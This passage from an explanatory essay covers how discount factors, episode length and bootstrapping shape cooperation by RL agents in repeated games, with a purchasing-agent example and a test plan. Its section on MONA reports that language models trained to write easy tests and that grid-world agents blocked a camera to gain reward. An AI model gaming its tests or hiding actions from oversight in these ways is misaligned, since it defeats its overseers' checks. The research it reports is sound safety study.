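Krueger and colleagues worried about harmful cases, such as a recommendation system that learns to change its users' interests because this makes them easier to predict. The same mechanism could also favour keeping promises. The purchasing agent from the earlier example receives a discount of 100 for a promise that later costs it 60. Suppose the company tries two versions of the agent on 30 orders each, with suppliers who remember broken promises, and keeps the more profitable one. The version that keeps its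 promises gains about 1,200, while the version that breaks the first promise gains 100 and receives no more discounts. The company would keep the version that keeps its promises, even though breaking the promise raised the return of that episode.

### Training that spans a partner's learning

An engineer can also deliberately extend the objective beyond a single episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train a "learning-aware" agent on a series of episodes while its partner learns. The partner is an ordinary learner that optimizes only the current episode's return and updates its policy after each episode. The learning-aware agent observes the whole series, and its return covers all of it.

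Suppose the series contains M episodes of T rounds each. The partner learns from B games played in parallel, because a single game gives too noisy a signal. The learning-aware agent maximises

(1/B) × the sum of its rewards over all M × T rounds in all B games

This sum is not discounted. If the agent exploits its partner in the first episode and the partner learns to defect, the agent's return includes the resulting loss in all later episodes. An ordinary learner's return would stop at round T and leave out this loss.

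The parallel games make it harder to work out which moves deserve credit. With 100 games, one move changes the partner's next update only about a hundredth as much as it would if the partner learned from that game alone, but the updated partner plays in all 100. If the algorithm credits a move only with later rewards in the same game, it misses about 99 percent of the move's effect on the partner's learning. The method of Meulemans and colleagues therefore credits each move with the remaining rewards in its own game's current episode and the rewards from later episodes of all the games.

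They first studied simple agents that remember one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate returns exactly. The results depended on who was in the group:

| Training partners of a learning-aware agent | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learners only | Extortion: it made cooperation worthwhile for the partner but kept the larger share |
| First ordinary learners, then another learning-aware agent | Extortion at first, then cooperation |
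| A mixture of ordinary and learning-aware agents | Cooperation with other learning-aware agents |
| Learning-aware agents only | Mutual defection |

The mixture worked because the two kinds of partner reward different behaviour. Ordinary, short-sighted learners can be shaped, so an agent that always defects can do better by teaching them to cooperate. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which makes fairer cooperation more profitable. The far-sighted agents needed the short-sighted learners in order to cooperate, because when everyone is learning-aware, nobody changes policy during the series, so no agent can observe that its defections teach others to defect.

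Neural networks trained with the new method showed the same pattern, and they also failed when there were no ordinary learners. Two comparison methods that gave too much weight to the current episode led the whole group to defect. In a more complex game, where two players harvest apples and share the work of cleaning a river, agents trained with the new method divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less.

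Extending the return prolongs the incentive to cooperate, but there is still a final round. Against ordinary learners, the trained networks rarely defected early in the series, when the partner still had time to learn from a defection. Towards the end, they exploited partners they had taught to cooperate.

Looking further ahead can also make cooperation harder. Meulemans and colleagues tested an earlier method, LOLA, in which an agent predicts how its partner will change over upcoming learning steps. Two such agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

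### Seconds or turns?

Agents that plan for the future may measure it in different units. A player that discounts the future at a rate r per second needs a way to tell how many seconds have passed. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which may not contain that information.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

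With the version of GPT-5.1 used in ChatGPT, 4 percent of the 300 pairs that knew only the total time reached a deal, compared with 32 percent of the 300 that saw a countdown. Sehgal and colleagues then limited the number of messages instead of the time, with limits ranging from five to nine. The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations at every limit. The timed negotiations had averaged about seven messages, so they offered a similar number of opportunities to agree.

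The models could have worked out the time from the transcript, because the prompt stated the speaking speed. At that speed, a limit of 240 seconds allows 600 words. They evidently didn't use this information well, although they easily handled a limit on the number of messages.

Without the simulated speaking time, the pattern at short deadlines was the same. With 30 seconds, 1 percent of pairs reached a deal without a countdown and 84 percent with one. With 60 seconds, the figures were 83 and 96 percent, and with 120 seconds or more, almost every pair succeeded in both conditions. In a second, harder negotiation with speaking time restored, no pair reached a deal without a countdown, and only 3 to 5 percent did with one, at limits of 360 to 480 seconds.

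The results for other models in the job negotiation varied widely:

| Model | Deals with a countdown | Deals with total time only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT version | 32.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 3.0% | 0% |
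| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% |

Only half of these differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Qwen3-8B with reasoning often ran out of time because it generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message.

Sehgal and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor tracking of time. That can't be the whole explanation, because two thirds of the GPT-5.1 pairs still failed when a countdown showed them exactly how long they had. Repeated reminders that the deadline was approaching led to more deals than the countdown did, even though they contained no numbers. The models also had trouble using the number of seconds left to decide when to settle.

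The experiment tested deadlines, not discounting, and all the models date from 2025. But it gives a reason to doubt that a language-model agent will notice when its dealings speed up, because these models follow turns much more reliably than elapsed time when the two diverge. The earlier experiment with delayed responses couldn't separate them, since each decision took one simulated second. An agent that learns from its prompt that it will deal with a supplier 1,000 times a day may take those rounds into account, but running the same transcript faster gives it no new information.

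### How much of the original claim survives?

Training on short episodes doesn't reward an agent for protecting rounds after the episode ends, which removes one reason for it to care about them. The claim that the agent will be myopic is strongest when it is trained from scratch on its own payoffs, in episodes that can't affect one another and with no selection between learners, because it then has little other reason to care about later rounds. A language model has other sources of concern for the future, and experiments that tell models the ending probability or discount factor show that some models use them.

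None of those experiments compared models trained on episodes of different lengths. Nor did the experimenters train the models to maximise their own payoff in single rounds. Such training might weaken a tendency to cooperate that the models had learned from text. A direct test would train two copies of one language model on the standard dilemma, one in single-round episodes and the other in long episodes with random endings. Both copies would then play the same partners, with the same stated chance of another round.

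If the copy trained on single rounds defected even when the game had only a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, training would have taught it either to defect in this game or to consider only the present round. If it cooperated at 10 percent and defected at 75 percent, it would still be able to take future rounds into account, even though its training episodes had none. Cooperation at both would be harder to interpret, because GPT-4o mini already behaves that way. A model that cooperates when the game will probably end after the current round may also be either generous or insensitive to how long the game is likely to last.

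## How can training be set up and checked so that it matches the game?

Suppose the purchasing agents of two companies trade with each other every 10 seconds, and each trade is one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma. The relationship has the same chance of ending after each round and lasts an hour, or 360 rounds, on average. The continuation probability is therefore 1 − 1/360, or about 0.9972. A delay of 10 seconds hardly reduces the value of a payoff, so δ is also about 0.9972. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating earns an average of 1,080 points and defecting earns 364.

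An engineer trains these agents with 40 steps per round and γ = 0.98 per step. The next round's payoff arrives 40 steps later, so its weight is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.446, which is below the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2. Under the training objective, cooperating is worth 5.41 and defecting is worth 5.80. An agent that maximises this objective will therefore defect and lose about 700 points in the real relationship.

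If the agents instead trade once a second and the relationship still lasts an hour on average, δ rises to about 0.9997. The weight in training stays at 0.446, because a round still takes 40 steps.

To match the original game, the engineer needs γ⁴⁰ = 0.9972, which gives γ ≈ 0.99993. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at much lower values. γ = 0.983 reaches the grim-trigger threshold, and γ = 0.99 gives a weight (γ⁴⁰) of 0.669, just enough for tit-for-tat. But Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated only at weights well above the threshold, so an engineer might start at γ = 0.999, which gives a weight of 0.96.

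All these values assume that the training objective includes rounds after the current one. If every episode ends after one round, even γ = 1 puts no weight on later rounds.

### Setting γ from a length of time

An engineer can avoid the mistake by choosing the horizon in seconds and calculating γ from it. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, did this for a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. They compared controllers that acted at different intervals and set

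γ = 1 − Δt/T_h

where Δt is the time between decisions and T_h is the horizon, both in the same units. In one set of experiments, T_h was 10 units of simulated time and Δt ranged from 0.25 to 8, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2. Training worked better this way than with the same γ for every interval.

For the purchasing agents, a step lasts 0.25 seconds and the horizon is 3,600 seconds, which again gives γ ≈ 0.99993. If the agents run ten times as fast with the same horizon, a step lasts 0.025 seconds and γ rises to about 0.999993.

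The formula is close to the exponential rule of Tallec and colleagues when steps are short compared with the horizon, but the two differ when steps are long. At Δt = 8 and T_h = 10, the formula gives 0.2 and the exponential rule gives exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. The exponential rule is better if γ stands for a constant risk per second that the relationship will end.

Researchers also define the horizon in different ways. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for a horizon of h steps, which gives the discounted rewards the same average delay as h equally weighted rewards. An hour of trading takes 14,400 steps, so this formula gives γ ≈ 0.99986 for a one-hour horizon. Under the usual measure, 1/(1 − γ), the same γ gives a horizon of 7,200 steps, or half an hour.

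### Why a high γ makes learning noisier

A learning agent judges its actions by the returns that follow them, and a higher γ brings more chance events into each return. Suppose the payoff in each round varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of other rounds. If w is the weight on the next round, the standard deviation of the discounted total is

1/√(1 − w²)

This is about 1.1 points at w = 0.446 and 13.4 at w = 0.9972, so at the higher weight the agent needs hundreds of returns to reliably detect that a single defection against tit-for-tat loses about 1 point.

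Many short steps make the problem worse. With γ = 0.99993, about 14,400 decisions fall within the horizon, and the algorithm has to identify which of them affected a given reward. Holme and colleagues had the same difficulty when their controllers acted often, so they described the engine from a viewpoint that moved with the waves, which let the controllers act less often. For the purchasing agents, an engineer could treat an agent's whole part in a trade as one step. A γ of 0.9972 would then match the game, although the algorithm could no longer link the reward to a particular part of a long message.

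Hilton and colleagues isolated the effect of a long horizon on training in a task where an agent labels handwritten digits. A label never affects later digits, so counting later rewards only adds noise. Increasing the horizon h from 1 to 256 mainly multiplied the best model size for a given amount of computation by a constant, with little change in how fast that size grew with computation. In this simple task, training therefore needed more computation when the horizon was longer.

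*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games with either no resets or resets after which rewards still counted. All five performed poorly when γ was very high or when the same constant was added to every reward.

Reward centering reduces both problems by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward. If the purchasing agents usually earn 3 points per round, centering changes the value of steady cooperation from 1,080 to 0. The network then no longer has to represent a 1-point difference on top of a total of more than 1,000. Centering improved all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, but less steeply. Centering also requires an interaction without a final step, because if an agent can influence when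 an episode ends, subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best.

### Carrying the relationship across a reset

Even with a suitable γ, an episode that stops after a few rounds cuts off most of the relationship. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard remedy, bootstrapping at time limits. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by moving the estimate towards a target after each step. Let r be the reward just received and v(s′) the estimated value of the next situation. If the time limit is a real part of the task, the target is

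- r at the time limit or any other ending
- r + γ·v(s′, time remaining) otherwise

If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the target is

- r when the task itself ends
- r + γ·v(s′) otherwise, including at the time limit

If each trade is a single step with a weight of 0.9972, and training cuts off two cooperating agents after a round, the target for that round is 3 without bootstrapping and about 1,080 (3 + 0.9972 × 1,080) with it.

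Pardo and colleagues showed the difference with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. When an agent could observe the time remaining in a 300-step episode, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because falling afterwards did not reduce its reward. This is like defecting in the last round of a repeated game. An agent trained with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

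Results on how much bootstrapping matters are mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no effect in robot-control tasks with limits of 1,000 steps, and suggested the limits were long enough not to matter. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements on similar tasks with the same default limit, and describes the treatment of time limits as "often overlooked or left undocumented". For the purchasing agents, the importance of bootstrapping depends on γ. At γ = 0.98, rewards more than 1,000 steps away have practically no weight. At γ = 0.99993, they carry 93 percent of the total weight, so cutting episodes off after 1,000 steps without bootstrapping would remove most of the objective.

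In a repeated game, bootstrapping works only if the partner remembers what happened before the cut. The table shows the value of each choice in a one-round episode against a partner who plays grim trigger, with a weight of 0.9972 on the next round and exact estimates of later rewards.

| What continues after the cut | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 |
| Partner's memory only | 3 | 5 |
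| Estimated later rewards only | 1,798 | 1,800 |
| Both | 1,080 | 364 |

With both the partner's memory and the estimated rewards, one-round episodes give the agent the same incentives as an unbroken relationship.

The estimates also have to be accurate for situations that follow a defection. If every episode starts with a cooperating partner, the agent gets no practice with a retaliating one, and its estimates there may be badly wrong. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting situations when episodes are short. The engineer could start some episodes partway through a relationship, including just after one agent has defected.

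To save a relationship and resume it later, the training program must store the partner's memory and the agent's own records, and reload them together. For language models, the saved transcript gets longer with every trade. Algorithms such as GRPO usually don't estimate later reward, so the engineer would have to add an estimate or train on longer runs.

### Maximising the average reward

An engineer can also drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step over an interaction with no last step. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) lists average reward and discounted reward as the two established approaches to training without episodes. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever averages 3 points per round, compared with 1 for defecting forever.

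A one-off gain or loss does not change the average payoff over an endless relationship. An agent that exploits its partner once and then returns to mutual cooperation has the same long-run average as one that never defects. Training an agent to maximize this average also suits only very long relationships. If the real chance of another round is 0.4, an agent trained this way will cooperate in a game where it should defect.

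Training in one endless relationship can also get stuck. Wan and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if the agent can enter a bad situation and never leave it. A single exploratory defection against a partner who plays grim trigger creates this problem. The algorithms tested often failed to escape bad situations even when escape was possible. On a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up, occasional random resets roughly tripled how much one algorithm, SAC, improved on random behaviour.

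For the purchasing agents, changing partners at random would solve these problems together. After each trade, the program replaces the partner with probability 1/360, and the new partner knows nothing of the past. The average reward per round is the expected total from one relationship divided by 360. In that total, a payoff k rounds ahead has weight 0.9972ᵏ, the same weight as in the game. The agent also gets a fresh start after a failed relationship. The noise would remain because the agent would still have to learn from relationships that last hundreds of rounds.

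### When a short horizon is deliberate

A long horizon also lets an agent learn multi-step strategies that its designers would reject if they understood them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short horizon as a safeguard. The method rewards each step with its immediate payoff plus the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later. The algorithm ignores rewards from later steps, as with γ = 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

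In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate, more thorough tests.

The same approach could produce cooperation without a shadow of the future. In the standard game, defecting gains at most 2 points in the current round, so an approval bonus of more than 2 points for cooperating makes cooperation the best choice in every round. But the partner's later response then plays no part in training, so the agent learns to cooperate, forgive or retaliate only where the overseer already sees why it should. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss, noting that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to discover a brilliant strategy that looks like a mistake to its overseer.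 They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

The overseer must also base approval on predicted consequences rather than waiting to observe them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen model actually did next, the agent again learned a hidden multi-step strategy. Similarly, an overseer who waited to see whether a supplier retaliated would let later consequences affect training again.

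Good approval may be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. In the original results, agents cheated this way in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model. In the best version, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It was trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low score may mostly reflect too little training.

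MONA removes a reward for long-term strategies, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that the trained agent may still pursue them.

### A test plan

To find out why an agent cooperates, a researcher can change one feature of the setup at a time. Suppose the purchasing agents start with γ = 0.999, 40 steps per round and episodes of 200 rounds, without bootstrapping. The partner always plays tit-for-tat, so the agent can recover from a defection. The researcher retrains the agent for each of the first three tests below. For the last two, they freeze the trained policy and change only the conditions in which it plays.

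| What changes | Values to compare | Expected if the training objective explains behaviour | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.98, 0.99, 0.999 | Cooperation rises with γ | No change: the agent has habits from earlier training, or learning failed |
| Steps per round | 40, 400, 1,000 | Cooperation falls as rounds take more steps | No change: the discount between rounds has little influence |
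| Episode length | 1, 5, 200 rounds | No cooperation in one-round episodes | Cooperation there: it has a source other than rewards from later rounds |
| Stated continuation probability | 0.25, 0.9 | No change, if training never included such a statement | More cooperation at 0.9: the agent uses what it knows about the future |
| Seconds per round | 10, 1 | No change | A change: the agent can observe time, or the speed-up altered something else |

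The three values of γ give weights of 0.45, 0.67 and 0.96 on the next round. Lengthening the round at γ = 0.999 lowers the weight from 0.96 to 0.67 and then to 0.37. The extra steps should have no effect on payoffs. They could still reduce cooperation by making learning harder, so the researcher should repeat the 400-step version with γ = 0.9999, which restores the weight to 0.96. If cooperation returns, the lower weight caused the drop in cooperation. If it doesn't, the longer rounds probably made learning too hard.

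In the episode-length test, every version needs the same total number of training rounds. Adding both bootstrapping and the partner's memory to the one-round version should restore cooperation, but adding only one should not.

A test of whether the agent responds to the stated probability must use games that have the same actual length under both descriptions. Otherwise, the agent might be responding to what happens in the game rather than to the statement.

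Agents that can read about time need a second version of the speed test, in which the prompt should give the seconds between trades and the average length of the relationship. With an average of 20 seconds, δ is about 0.61 when trades are 10 seconds apart and 0.95 when they are one second apart. Only the faster game can sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, so an agent that converts seconds into rounds should cooperate only in that game. An average of an hour is a poor choice, because δ is far above the threshold at both speeds and even a perfect reasoner would behave the same way in both games.

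Changing one setting at a time can mislead if the best value of another setting changes with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore varied related settings together and included the learning rate in every group. Similarly, the researcher should search for a good learning rate at each value of γ and each round length, and train several agents from different random seeds. Otherwise, cooperation might fall at high γ only because the old learning rate no longer works.

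### What a paper should report

A reader can check a claim about cooperation only if the paper gives enough information to calculate the weight on the next round. The right-hand column shows what the engineer would report for the purchasing agents if they were trained with the original γ of 0.98 on one-round episodes without bootstrapping.

| What to report | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Payoffs and the thresholds they imply | 3, 1, 5 and 0; 1/2 for grim trigger, 2/3 for tit-for-tat |
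| What counts as a step, and steps per round | One decision; 40 |
| Training discount, and where it applies | 0.98 after every step |
| Weight on the next round if the episode continued | 0.446 |
| Episode length and how episodes end | One round, fixed |
| Treatment of time limits | No bootstrapping |
| What continues after a reset | Neither the partner nor its memory |
| Chance of another round in use, and what the agent knows of it | 0.9972; the agent isn't told |
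| Time between rounds, and whether the agent can observe it | 10 seconds; it cannot |
| Rewards other than the game's payoffs | None |

The paper should also give the learning rate and the amount of exploration and training. It should report the results of each run separately, because an average of 50 percent cooperation could mean that every agent cooperates half the time or that half the agents always cooperate. Finally, it should report what the agents do after a forced defection and against a partner who always defects.
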